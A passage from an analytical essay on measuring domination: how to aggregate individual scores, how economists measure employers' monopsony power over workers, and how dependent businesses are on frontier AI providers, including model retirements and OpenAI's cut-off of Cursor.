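Children complicate the total because parents inevitably hold some arbitrary power over them. A country with many children can therefore have a higher total than one with few, even if its laws are better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that children's rights were a gain because they reduced this power, but that removing all of it might destroy family life. The abstract of Lovett's 2010 book refers to minimising "avoidable" domination, which suggests subtracting whatever no feasible reform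 could remove. That amount is hard to estimate, so publishing separate totals for adults and children is simpler.

### Totals, averages and population size

If 1,000 people in a town each have a domination score of 0.1 and 100 people in a labour camp each have a score of 0.8, the town's total is 100 and the camp's is 80, so the town ranks as worse. The total also falls whenever the population does, and would be lowest in a society with no members.

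Dividing by population gives 0.1 for the town and 0.8 for the camp, which is more sensible. But adding anyone with a below-average score also lowers the average, as happened when the ministry included office workers in its survey.

In his work on how far states disrespect rights, Cote suggests a way to choose between the sum and the average. If the United States had ten times as many violations as Canada and ten times as many people, he argues, neither country would have done better, so a comparison of countries should divide by population. But someone deciding whether to violate a group's rights has just as much reason to refrain, however many other people live nearby. A government deciding how much a case of domination matters should therefore not divide by population. When a reform leaves the population unchanged, the sum and the average always rise or fall together, so either one shows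 whether the reform helps.

### Many small scores against a few large ones

Dividing by population fails when the camp is part of a larger society. Suppose two countries have 1,000 people each. In the first, everyone scores 0.1, while in the second, 100 people score 0.8 and the other 900 score 0. The second country has both the lower total (80 against 100) and the lower average (0.08 against 0.1).

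Squaring each score before adding reverses the order. The first country gets 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and the second gets 100 × 0.64 = 64. Whether to square is a question about how many mild cases are as bad as one severe case, and each rule has a definite answer:

| Rule | Number of people at 0.1 who count as much as one person at 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Plain sum | 8 |
| Sum of squares | 64 |
| Sum of cubes | 512 |
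| Excess over a cut-off of 0.5 | No number is enough |

Lovett's phrase about counting each member's domination equally could mean that a score counts the same whoever has it, or that every point counts the same, however many points the person already has. Squaring the scores is compatible only with the first reading.

If a score of 0.8 already means eight times as much domination as 0.1, squaring the scores arguably counts severity twice. The assessor can reply that the score measures how much domination someone suffers, while squaring adds a separate judgement that relieving the worst-off matters more. But the two are hard to separate if the scores come from multiplying components together and "eight times as much" has no independent meaning. The assessor should publish how many mild cases the whole procedure treats as equal to one severe case.

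The order of squaring and adding also matters, because most people are under more than one power-holder. A woman whose employer and husband each score 0.4 contributes 0.32 to the total if the assessor squares the scores and then adds them, or 0.64 if the assessor adds first. Adding first seems better, because two moderate power-holders over one person then count as worse than one over each of two people.

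### Cote's measure of disrespect for rights

Cote's measure gives each person a list of rights. Each right is a set of things that the person must be free to do or that others owe them. The depth of a violation is the share of the set that is missing. Cote multiplies the depth by the right's importance, which ranges from 0 to 1, and adds up the results for each person.

Suppose a journalist's right to free speech has an importance of 1 and covers ten kinds of statement, of which the state blocks four. Her right to travel has an importance of 0.5, and the state blocks half of the journeys it covers. Her total is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The state's score is then:

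(γ(f₁) + γ(f₂) + … + γ(fₙ)) / n

Here f₁ to fₙ are the totals for the n people in the country, and γ is any function that rises more and more steeply, such as squaring. Cote derives this form from several conditions. For example, it must not matter who the victims are, and duplicating the whole population must leave the score unchanged. Spreading the same violations more unequally must make the score worse. (The proof in his appendix says that γ flattens out, but this must be a slip, since a flattening function would reward a state for piling its violations onto a few people.)

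Cote also requires that the choice of unit not matter. As he writes it, doubling everyone's total would leave the state exactly as illiberal as before, which contradicts his condition that more disrespect is worse. If he means only that changing the unit should not change the ranking of countries, γ has to be a power function, such as a square or a cube.

He also offers a version that compares people with one another, giving the most weight to the person whose rights the state disrespects most, the next most to the second, and so on. People whom a reform doesn't touch can then affect whether it counts as an improvement. Suppose the weights for three people are 3, 1.5 and 1, and a reform lowers one person's total from 0.5 to 0.45 but raises another's from 0 to 0.1. If the third person's total is 0.4, the weighted sum falls from 2.1 to 2.05, which is an improvement. If the third person's total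 is 0.8, the sum rises from 3.15 to 3.175, which is not. If the totals are squared and added instead, the reform is an improvement in both cases.

Cote leans towards the comparative version because part of what makes slavery intolerable is that the masters enjoy every liberty the slaves lack. That is a good reason when the measure covers only rights. But a domination score usually takes account of the master's position already, through the imbalance of power or a separate score for each side, so weighting people by rank as well might count it twice. The version with squares also needs less data.

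Neither version measures domination without changes. A master who lets his slave travel blocks no journeys but still dominates him. Cote's framework accepts any list of rights, so the assessor could add a right not to be under anyone's unchecked power. The assessor would then have to work out how far each person's situation violates that right, which means scoring domination in the usual way.

### One power-holder with many subjects

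A messaging service has 2 million subscribers, each with a domination score of 0.05, and the same country has 10,000 domestic workers, each with a score of 0.5. The subscribers' total is 100,000 and the workers' is 5,000. If the scores are squared before they are added, the subscribers' total is still larger, at 5,000 to 2,500. An error of 0.02 in each subscriber's score would change their unsquared total by 40,000, so when one power-holder has this many subjects, the total is reliable only if their small individual scores are accurate.

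Scoring the subscribers one at a time can also hide why nothing constrains the service. Suppose it can add a $20 charge to every account without giving a reason. The charge brings in $40 million, but nobody will pay a lawyer $5,000 to recover $20. The service has to take the risk of a lawsuit seriously only if the law allows one subscriber to sue on behalf of all of them. Otherwise, it is protected because each loss is so small. Similarly, the service could not survive a million subscribers leaving, though it would not notice losing one.

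The assessor should therefore ask what the subscribers could do together and whether they have any way to organise, as the technicians did by forming a union. Any collective power they have limits the service's power, so it should count in each subscriber's score. Giving the group a separate score as well would count the subscribers twice.

A company with millions of users may also be able to influence the legislators who would regulate it. No individual subscriber's score will show this, so the assessor should score the company's power over the legislature as a separate relationship.

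### The state's power and the power it removes

Republican theorists have long distinguished imperium, domination by the state, from dominium, domination by private parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that without criminal and civil law, stronger people would have arbitrary power over weaker ones, so some state power reduces domination overall. But prosecutors and welfare officials also have discretion, and a law meant to free people from dependence on an employer can leave them dependent on a government office.

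Suppose a government sets up inspectors who may enter any home with a domestic worker. The 10,000 workers' scores fall from 0.5 to 0.3. The inspectors now have some power over the workers and over the 10,000 people who employ them. Everything depends on how tightly the law constrains the inspectors:

| | Inspectors' score over each person | Plain total | Total of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspectors | 0 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
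| Entry only on published grounds, with a right of appeal | 0.02 | 3,400 | 908 |
| Entry whenever an inspector likes | 0.12 | 5,400 | 1,188 |

For simplicity, the table squares each relationship separately. On the plain total, inspectors who can act as they choose are worse than no inspectors, and the break-even score is 0.10. On the total of the squares, they are a large improvement, and the break-even score is about 0.28. So a rule that gives priority to severe cases also tends to justify a more powerful state, because state power is often spread thinly over many people while private domination can be intense for a few.

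The assessor might also count the government's own domination more heavily than the domination it fails to prevent. Cote thinks individuals have much more reason to avoid violating rights than to stop others from violating them. If the same holds for governments and state domination counts double, the break-even score on the plain total falls to 0.05.

Another approach is to keep private and state domination separate. According to Cotton, the republican state exists to reduce private domination, and the need to avoid state domination limits how it may do so. An assessor could apply this by minimising the private total while capping the state's score over any person at, say, 0.05. The cap would rule out inspectors with unchecked discretion, whichever total was used. The drawback is that it would rule them out even in a country where domestic workers scored 0.95 and no better-constrained inspectorate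 was possible.

The assessor should publish separate totals for state and private domination. In a country of 10 million people, an error of 0.01 in the state's score shifts the combined total by 100,000, twenty times the total for all the domestic workers.

Neither total is enough to decide what a government should do overall. MacGilvray notes that Lovett's 2022 book allows other values to outweigh freedom from domination in particular cases, such as parenting and political activism. MacGilvray also notes that markets might be justified by their other advantages even if they inherently involve domination.

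### Indices that already exist

No government scores every relationship in its country, so an assessor will be tempted to use existing indices. The best known were built for other purposes:

| Index | What it measures | Nearest component | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) | Experts' ratings of elections, courts, legislatures and civil liberties | Arbitrariness of state power | Cost of leaving, and most private power |
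| World Justice Project Rule of Law Index | Surveys of households and legal practitioners about courts, corruption, regulation and rights | Arbitrariness, on the procedural conception | Cost of leaving, and imbalance between private parties |
| Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index | Interviews with women and men about farm decisions, assets, income, group membership and time | Imbalance within the household | What a woman would lose by leaving, and what constrains her husband |

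The agricultural index is the only one of these designed around relations within the household, and it uses Alkire and Foster's counting method. But it largely records who makes decisions now, so a wife whose husband lets her run the farm may count as empowered even if he could take back control tomorrow. Household surveys about who decides on a woman's health care or visits to her relatives have the same weakness. Adding a question about what would happen if the couple disagreed would help.

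Cote criticises two other indices. The Human Freedom Index, from the Cato and Fraser Institutes, averages 76 indicators that each run from 0 to 10. The Gastil scale rates countries from 1 to 7 on checklists of political rights and civil liberties. He compares averaging such different things to averaging his weight and his body temperature. A more basic problem with using the Human Freedom Index to measure domination is that it rests on Berlin's idea of liberty, so rules that protect workers from dismissal can lower a country's score even if they make employers' power less arbitrary.

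Combining separate national indices of dependency and arbitrariness would not show whether the same people score high on both. Suppose that in one country half the people score 0.9 on both components and the other half score 0.1 on both. In another country, half score 0.9 on dependency and 0.1 on arbitrariness, and the other half have the reverse scores. Both countries would average 0.5 on each component, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25 for both. But if the assessor multiplies each person's scores and then averages the results, the first country gets 0.41 and the second 0.09. The assessor therefore needs data on both components for the same people to distinguish the two countries.

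### Trends, reforms and rankings

A society-wide figure is easiest to use for comparing reforms within one country. If the figure is a sum of scores or of squared scores, the assessor needs scores only for the people whom at least one of the reforms would affect. If the method understates every score by a fifth, the ranking of the reforms stays the same.

Trends are harder to measure, because a reform can change how openly people answer. Suppose the true average falls from 0.50 to 0.40 after a new labour law, while workers who used to reveal 60% of what their employers could do to them now reveal 90%. The measured average will rise from 0.30 to 0.36, and the law will appear to have failed. So part of the evidence should come from sources that don't depend on people's willingness to talk, such as contracts, visa rules and court records.

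Rankings of countries need the most caution, because countries can differ more in openness than in domination, and the choice between sums, averages and squares can reverse the order. If one country has lower scores than another at every point in the distribution, from its most dominated tenth to its least, it has less domination per person whether the assessor averages the scores or their squares. If the distributions cross, the assessor should publish both and state how many mild cases would have to count as much as one severe case for the order to change.

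## What the measurement of employers' power over workers shows

No country has domination scores for all its relationships, but economists have spent decades measuring one kind of private power, employers' power over pay, which they call monopsony. Joan Robinson introduced the word in 1933 for a market with a single buyer, such as the labor market in a mining town with one employer. Economists now use it for any employer that can cut pay without losing all its workers.

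Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, define monopsony power by the elasticity of labour supply to the firm. If the elasticity is 2, a firm that cuts pay by 10% loses about 20% of its workforce. In a perfectly competitive market the elasticity is infinite, because everyone leaves after the smallest cut.

Monopsony power, like domination, exists whether or not anyone uses it. A minimum wage may force a firm to pay workers everything they add to its revenue, but on this definition the firm still has monopsony power, because it could cut pay if the law changed. Republican theorists would count the law as a constraint on the firm, so the elasticity measures dependency but not arbitrariness.

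### The wage formula

Suppose each worker adds $30 an hour to a warehouse's revenue (the worker's marginal product) and the elasticity is 2. At $20 an hour the warehouse attracts 100 workers and makes $10 an hour on each, or $1,000 in total. At $21 it attracts about 110 and makes about $992, because it has to pay the extra dollar to everyone. At $19 it keeps about 90 and makes about $993. So $20 is the most profitable wage.

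In general, if a worker adds p, the wage is w and the firm attracts L(w) workers, its profit is (p − w) × L(w). This is highest when the profit from the extra workers that a slightly higher wage attracts equals the cost of paying everyone more:

(p − w) × L′(w) = L(w)

The elasticity e is w × L′(w) / L(w), so (p − w)/w = 1/e, and therefore:

w = p × e/(1 + e)

An elasticity of 2 means the firm pays 67% of the marginal product, 4 means 80% and 9 means 90%. The markdown is the share the firm doesn't pay, 1/(1 + e), where e is the elasticity.

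The elasticity also implies an average exit cost. If it stays at 2 however far pay falls, 25 of the 100 workers would stay even at $10. On average, the lowest wage a worker would accept is $13.33, so she would lose $6.67 an hour by leaving, a third of her pay. In this model the average exit cost as a share of pay is also 1/(1 + e). But few studies observe pay far below its current level, so the average relies on extrapolation.

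The markdown is also evidence of the employer's dependence on its workers. When a worker leaves, the warehouse loses the $10 an hour it made from her, which is more than she loses on average. But as with Nadia and the hospital, comparing the losses in dollars hides the imbalance of power.

### Watching who quits

A firm's size depends on how many people join and leave. Pay affects both, so the elasticity of labour supply to the firm is the response of recruitment plus the response of quitting. Payroll records show when people leave, but firms rarely keep good data on everyone who might have joined. Sokolova and Sorensen (2020), in *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, describe the shortcut that Alan Manning proposed in 2003. In a stable labour market, one firm's recruits are largely other firms' leavers, so he assumed the two responses are equally strong and doubled the response of quitting.

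*If You Don't Like Your Job, Can You Always Quit?* (Naidu and Carr 2022) describes a study by Ihsaan Bassier, Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu that used this method. It followed people who had earned the same wage at the same firm and then left for firms that paid differently, and recorded how long they stayed in the next job. A 10% lower wage raised the probability of quitting by about 20%, which is a quit elasticity of about 2. Doubling that gives a labor supply elasticity of about 4, so workers would receive 80% of their marginal product.

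The quit rate alone is a poor measure of dependency. Low-wage workers change jobs often, but Naidu and Carr report that these workers' quits respond less to pay than other workers' quits do.

How strongly quitting responds to pay also differs between groups. In US survey data, Naidu and Carr found a quit elasticity of 0.16 for men and 0.09 for women, and 0.12 for white workers and 0.07 for Black workers. They think these figures are far too low, because many of the things that affect pay in the survey also affect quitting, but that the comparisons are still informative. Robinson had suggested that one cause of the gap between men and women was that wives were expected to move for their husbands' jobs and not the reverse. If so, a husband's power at home makes his wife more dependent on her employer, and an assessor who scored only the job would miss this source of dependency.

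### Paying people at random

A firm that raises pay may also be hiring better managers, which makes it impossible to tell which change kept its workers. Randomising pay solves this problem. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform where employers post short tasks, researchers offered workers who had finished a first task the chance to label more images, at a rate drawn at random between 5 and 15 cents each. In *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets*, Dube, Jacobs and colleagues (2020) analysed five such experiments and a large set of ordinary tasks from the platform. Both the experiments and the ordinary tasks gave an elasticity of about 0.1, which means that an employer who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of its workers.

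Taken literally, the formula implies that these employers could pay 9% of what the work is worth. But that does not make them severe dominators, since a worker who skips a task loses only a few cents. An elasticity measures losses as a share of what one employer pays, so the assessor also needs to know how much of the worker's living comes from that employer. Amazon's ability to close a worker's account, which the experiments did not vary, may matter far more than any one employer's power.

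In another experiment, Sydnee Caldwell and Emily Oehlsen offered Uber drivers 10% to 50% higher earnings per trip for a week. Drivers who could also work for Lyft, a rival service, responded significantly more. Caldwell and colleagues' central estimate of the quit elasticity is still only about 2, even though switching takes little more than opening another app.

### Counting employers

Another approach measures how few employers there are. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of employers' percentage shares of a market, so a single employer scores 10,000 and ten of equal size score 1,000. José Azar, Ioana Marinescu, Marshall Steinbaum and Bledi Taska calculated concentration in US labour markets from firms' online job vacancies. Summarising such research, Naidu and Carr report that wages are 0.1% to 1% lower where concentration is 10% higher.

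The index depends on how the market is defined. Suppose Nadia's hospital employs 40 laboratory technicians and the clinic employs 10. If the market is the town, the index is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If the market also includes the hospital in the other city, which employs 50, the index drops to 4,200, though Nadia is no more able to leave.

Concentration is also only one source of employers' power. Workers may stay because they don't know about other jobs, or because they like their colleagues or their short commute. Naidu and Posner (2021), in *Labor Monopsony and the Limits of the Law*, call much employer power "frictional" because it exists without concentration or artificial barriers to entry. Uber drivers and Mechanical Turk workers can reach other employers with a click, so an assessor who looked only at concentration would wrongly conclude that employers had little power over them. Conversely,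 Caldwell and colleagues point out that a very large employer may have little power if its workers see other jobs as close substitutes.

Changes in employer concentration are more useful than its level for measuring employers' power. Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found that hospital mergers that greatly increased concentration slowed wage growth, especially where unions were weak. The mergers removed some of workers' alternatives whether unions were weak or strong, but strong unions seem to have limited how hospitals used the extra power.

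### Estimating what workers produce

Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein measured the markdown itself in US manufacturing from 1976 to 2014. They estimated how output depends on labour and other inputs, calculated how much revenue another worker would add, and compared this with wages. Caldwell and colleagues report that wages averaged 65% of that added revenue. The gap narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s, then widened.

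65% corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.9 under the wage formula, but this calculation works only if firms set wages as the formula assumes. Caldwell and colleagues warn that the estimates are sensitive to modelling choices and data errors, and that separating firms' power over workers from their power over customers requires further assumptions.

### Why the methods disagree

Sokolova and Sorensen collected 1,320 estimates from 53 studies and found a large gap between the results of two methods that use much the same information. Direct estimates measure how much the number of workers changes when pay changes. Their median elasticity is about 1.4, which implies that workers receive 58% of their marginal product. Inverse estimates measure how much pay changes when the number of workers changes. Their median is 0.07, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 14 and pay only 7% below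 marginal product.

Part of the gap may be statistical. In a single set of data, the product of the two regressions' slopes equals the share of variation that pay and size have in common, so the regressions agree only if every firm lies exactly on one line. The product of the two medians is about 0.1. This is only a rough guide because the medians come from different studies, but a low product would be expected if firms differed in size mostly for reasons other than pay, such as a good location. That would also explain why Sokolova and Sorensen found a smaller gap among studies that isolated a cause of the changes in pay or hiring.

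Sokolova and Sorensen (2021) suggest another explanation for the gap, which is that labour market institutions may restrain much of firms' power over wages. If they are right, the direct estimates show what employers could do, and the gap would be a rough measure of how far rules and contracts stop them. Nobody can use the gap this way until the statistical explanation is ruled out.

They also found that researchers tend not to report negative direct estimates, which would imply that raising pay drives workers away. This raises the average of the published direct estimates, so employers' power may be greater than that average suggests.

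The newest survey, by Caldwell and colleagues, covers 73 studies. The median elasticity is 1.9, and half of the estimates lie between 1.2 and 3.7. The last column below applies the wage formula to the median for each method.

| Method | Studies | Median elasticity | Implied share of marginal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised experiments | 7 | 2.13 | 68% |
| Outside changes to one employer's pay | 16 | 1.42 | 59% |
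| Changes in demand for a firm's output | 9 | 3.87 | 79% |
| Production data | 6 | 2.23 | 69% |
| Calibrated models | 5 | 1.73 | 63% |
| Comparisons without an experiment | 26 | 1.48 | 60% |

The studies of changes in demand probably overstate how easily workers move. A firm that suddenly gets more orders may advertise more widely or improve conditions as well as raise pay, but the method counts all the new recruits as a response to pay. Studies of outside pay changes avoid this problem if the employer changes nothing else, but their results vary widely. When a law raised nurses' pay at US veterans' hospitals, the number of nurses hardly changed, for an elasticity of 0.1. A large warehouse employer's voluntary $15 minimum wage gave an elasticity of about 17.

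Bassier and Manning (2025) estimate that the elasticity is 1 to 2 in the short run but 4 to 6 in the long run, because workers need time to find other jobs. By the formula, workers would receive 50% to 67% of their marginal product in the short run and 80% to 86% in the long run. An assessor will therefore find much more dependency when scoring it over a month than over several years.

Despite these disagreements, the measure changes with dependency as expected. A reform in the United Arab Emirates made it easier for migrant workers to change employers when their contracts expired. Caldwell and colleagues report that the elasticity rose from 1 to 2.5, which would raise a worker's share from 50% to 71%. The same measurement could show how much a domestic worker on a tied visa would gain from the right to change employers.

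### What pay leaves out

Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022), in *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, measured what workers would give up for better treatment. They recruited Walmart workers through Facebook advertisements and collected 10,211 surveys. Workers read descriptions of imaginary jobs elsewhere, with pay and conditions drawn at random, and said whether they would leave for them. Four of the conditions were grouped as "dignity": whether workers could express themselves, whether they could rely on co-workers, whether the supervisor treated them with respect, and whether the supervisor treated everyone fairly.

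Better treatment is worth 7% of pay if it attracts as many people as a 7% raise would. A typical difference in dignity (one standard deviation) was worth 6% to 8% of pay. Going from the worst to the best answer on all four questions was worth 20%, or $2.71 an hour at the sample's average wage of $13.54. The survey gave an elasticity of about 4.6, close to estimates from actual quits.

The 20% figure is useful for measuring domination because it puts a monetary value on dignity, which a supervisor can take away without changing anyone's pay. Dube, Naidu and Reich found that differences between stores accounted for about 31% of the variation in dignity, so local managers probably have some control over it.

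But the price probably understates how much respect matters to the worst-paid workers. Several conditions, including respect from a supervisor, were worth more at higher pay, so a worker who can barely cover her rent may accept an insult that she would not tolerate if she earned more.

The survey also shows how the standard measure can mislead. Workers who reported more dignity were less likely to leave for higher pay, so a store with considerate supervisors appears to have more power over its staff than one with rude supervisors. The assessor can correct for this, as with the kind master, by assuming that both stores treat their workers the same way.

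Daron Acemoglu, Alex He and Daniel le Maire studied companies in the United States and Denmark that began hiring managers with business degrees. Caldwell and colleagues report that wages fell, quits and profits rose, and productivity did not change. They infer that employers already had the power to hold down pay, but workplace norms had restrained them. If a change of manager was enough to remove that restraint, workers had been relying on something close to their bosses' goodwill, as people under a kind master do.

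### Clauses that bind and rules on dismissal

A non-compete clause bars workers from joining a rival for some time after they leave, so it raises the exit cost directly. If Nadia's contract kept her from working at the clinic for a year, her best alternative would be the hospital in the other city, and her exit cost would rise from $8,400 to $10,200.

Naidu and Carr explain why workers sign non-compete clauses without getting much in return. An employer would have to pay extra for one in a perfectly competitive market, and would have no use for one in a town where it was the only employer. Between these extremes, an employer can add the clause and lose few recruits. Caldwell and colleagues cite evidence from Evan Starr that non-competes are widespread even where courts will not enforce them, and in fast food, where there are hardly any trade secrets to protect. An unenforceable clause can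 still keep a worker in her job if she believes it binds her, so an assessor should ask workers what they believe they agreed to.

Dismissal law affects how arbitrary an employer's power is. Under employment at will, the usual rule in the United States, an employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason. In an 1884 case that Naidu and Carr quote, a Tennessee court said employers could dismiss workers "for good cause or for no cause, or even for bad cause". Under a just-cause rule, the employer needs an acceptable reason. An at-will worker and a just-cause worker with the same exit cost are equally dependent, but the at-will worker faces more arbitrary power. Elasticities don't measure this difference.

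The court defended the rule by pointing out that workers have the same right to leave. This assumes that workers can leave as easily as employers can dismiss them, and the low elasticities are evidence that many can't. Taylor claims that rules against dismissal make it harder to find another job. An assessor could test this by comparing how strongly quits respond to wages before and after a place adopts such a rule, but would still have to score the gain in protection separately.

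Enforcement can also change while the elasticity stays the same. Epic Systems, a software company, emailed its employees an agreement requiring individual arbitration of wage and hour disputes, and treated anyone who kept working as having accepted it. The US Supreme Court upheld such agreements in 2018. Each worker has to pursue a claim alone, which may cost more than the claim is worth, as with the messaging service's $20 charge.

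### From monopsony to domination

Naidu and Carr argue that market power "gives the capacity for employer domination", because an employer that can pay less without losing many workers can also abuse them or neglect their safety. They present this as economic support for Pettit's concern with arbitrary whim and for the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who compares changing employers to choosing which communist dictatorship to work for.

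The economist Tyler Cowen objects that competition restrains employers where there are many of them, and that firms have a reason to treat workers well because a good reputation attracts staff. Elasticities are low even where there are many employers, which is strong evidence against his first point. His second point is true for some workers, but Naidu and Carr answer that a firm designs its safety rules, benefits and harassment policies to keep the people most likely to leave. If a firm's white male engineers can easily find other jobs and its cleaners can't, good conditions for the engineers may do nothing for the cleaners.

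Anderson's comparison is harder to test with this evidence. The elasticity measures how easily people leave one employer for any alternative, including another employer with just as much discretion, so it could be high in Cotton's region of interchangeable factories. Economists also estimate an elasticity for the whole market, which measures how many people stop working when pay falls everywhere. This comes closer to measuring how hard it is to leave employers as a class, but Sokolova and Sorensen excluded it from their study.

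The markdown can also be a misleading measure of domination. One company might pay workers 60% of their marginal product but dismiss them only after an independent hearing, while another pays 95% and lets supervisors humiliate staff. The second may have much more arbitrary power over its workers, even though it takes less of what they produce.

An employer may even pay well to control its workers. Suppose a worker could earn $12 an hour elsewhere, working hard costs her the equivalent of $2 an hour, and the warehouse has a one in four chance of catching and firing her if she slacks. She will work hard only if she would lose at least $8 an hour by being fired, since a quarter of $8 is $2, so the warehouse has to pay her $20. Caldwell and colleagues show that a firm in this position may pay the full marginal product. The markdown is then zero, but the firm uses the threat of losing that $8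 an hour to control how she works.

If cameras raised the chance of catching her to one in two, the warehouse would need to pay only $16. Her exit cost would halve, though her employer would be watching her more closely. An assessor should therefore check whether a fall in exit costs came from better alternatives or a worse job before treating it as good news.

### Why economists could measure this

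Economists could compare many similar relationships, because thousands of people do the same job at one company or similar jobs at competing ones. This lets researchers see what happens when only the pay differs. They could not estimate an elasticity for a single bookkeeper in a family firm.

Researchers could also observe resignations, because payroll records show the date, the worker's old wage and often the next employer. Abusive remarks usually leave no record, and neither do complaints that workers decide not to make.

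Finally, some employers and governments changed pay for reasons unrelated to the workers, and some experimenters changed it at random, but hardly anyone randomises whether a manager may dismiss people without a reason. The closest substitute would be a law that applies on only one side of a border, or only to firms above a certain size. Comparing workers who are covered by the law with workers who are not could show how constraints on dismissal affect what workers dare to refuse.

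Pay also gave researchers a common unit for what employers and workers gain and lose. The independence of courts and a subject's say in the rules provide no such unit. Anyone measuring dependence on the companies that control the most capable AI systems would need to find out which of these conditions hold in that case.

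## Data on dependence on those who control frontier AI

A frontier AI holder, such as the American developer OpenAI or Anthropic, is a company, government or group that controls the use of the most capable AI systems. Most businesses that use advanced AI rent it. They send text to a model in another company's data centre and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. That company can raise the price, retire the model or refuse to serve a customer. To score a customer's dependence on a frontier AI holder, an assessor needs the same two exit costs as for the factory workers, one for leaving that provider and one for leaving every provider like it.

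### The cost of changing models

Changing models can look easy. Sečkár's Slovak blog post *Lacnejší model Anthropicu predbehol jeho vlajkovú loď*, written with help from AI, describes an engineer who does it by editing one line of a configuration file.

OpenAI's retirement of older models gives a better idea of how much work switching takes. On 11 June 2026 the company announced that GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 would stop working for developers on 11 December. TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), which relays OpenAI's documentation, reports that most code needs only a new model name. But the replacements don't accept some of the old settings, and one requires a different interface for using outside tools. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own data, stop working on the same day as the original models.

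Suppose an insurer uses GPT-5 mini to sort customers' letters, which takes 1 billion input tokens and 100 million output tokens a month. OpenAI charges $450 a month for this. Its recommended replacement would cost $1,500 a month, and its cheapest new model would cost $150. If checking that a new model sorts the letters correctly takes $10,000 of staff time, switching would add $22,600 to the insurer's costs over the first year with the recommended model, or $6,400 with the cheapest.

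The insurer's exit cost is what it would lose by moving from OpenAI to another provider. Neither figure measures that loss, because the insurer would pay it while staying with OpenAI. Since the insurer has to test a new model anyway, its exit cost could be close to zero if a rival sells a similar model at a similar price. A year earlier, it would have needed the tests only if it left, so its exit cost would have been about $10,000. The assessor should therefore record how soon the customer will have to change models even if it keeps the same provider.

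According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), from 1 December 2026 Google will automatically send requests for two older models it is retiring to newer ones. Customers' software will keep working, though the answers and the price may change. Customers who don't notice the change have no reason to compare providers.

### Which models count as substitutes

Spending records show which models customers treat as substitutes. Ramp, a payments company with more than 70,000 American business customers, can see which AI models many of them pay for. In July 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, its most capable public model. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (Sečkár, 2026), a press article based on Ramp's data, reports that businesses soon spent more on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, which fell to about a tenth of their spending on Anthropic's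 models.

Ramp's model-by-model figures cover a more technical group than its customers as a whole, and omit large corporations that manage their AI spending elsewhere. Some of the switching they show is between models from the same provider. Anyone who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 5 is still Anthropic's customer, so an assessor measuring dependence on Anthropic should count only other companies' models as substitutes.

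Customers can leave all the providers at once by switching to an open-weight model. Developers of these models publish them after training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a customer already has. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best models overall by four months.

The assessor can convert the lag into an exit cost by asking what a customer would lose by always using a model four months behind the best. The insurer would probably lose nothing. A security team defending a bank against attackers who have the newest models might lose a great deal. The loss also varies over time, because being four months behind matters more after a big advance than in a year with little progress.

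Some customers may not be free to use the open models that exist. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, reports that Cursor, a popular AI coding program, built one of its models on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models. The committees' report proposed banning these models from federal systems and contracts, and found that the United States had no open model with the price and performance the market required. If Congress adopted the ban, federal contractors' exit costs would rise even if the available models stayed the same.

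Other customers have switched models quickly. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, studied OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests to any of several hundred models. Chinese open-source models grew from a small fraction of its usage in March 2026 to more than half by the summer. But OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a hospital or a bank would switch. Usage also overstates how much valuable work has moved to these models, since cheaper tokens cut OpenRouter's revenue per token by about 60% over the same period.

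### OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Musk's companies had broken them before. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel for a limited time after Cursor was sold. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided, and OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any new models in the meantime.

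The available figures suggest that Cursor was not very dependent on OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic. He had a reason to play down the problem, and nobody outside the company has confirmed the number. AI Central's *Access Revoked* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor on the day of the announcement that OpenAI would end access.

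The 5% could also hide some very dependent people. It could mean that every developer used OpenAI's models for one request in twenty, in which case nobody would lose much, or that one developer in twenty used nothing else and would lose a tool they relied on for all their work. Those developers could have connected Cursor to their own OpenAI accounts, but Popular AI (2026) pointed out in the newsletter *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* that this would not restore some of Cursor's most convenient features.

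OpenAI seems to have depended on Cursor even less. AI Central puts Cursor's annualised revenue at roughly $4 billion. If Cursor spent all of it on AI models and OpenAI received 5% of that spending, a cut-off would cost OpenAI $200 million a year, or 0.5% of its annualised revenue of over $40 billion at the time. The real loss could be smaller, since many developers would have kept paying OpenAI directly. A public figure for what Cursor pays OpenAI would replace this guesswork.

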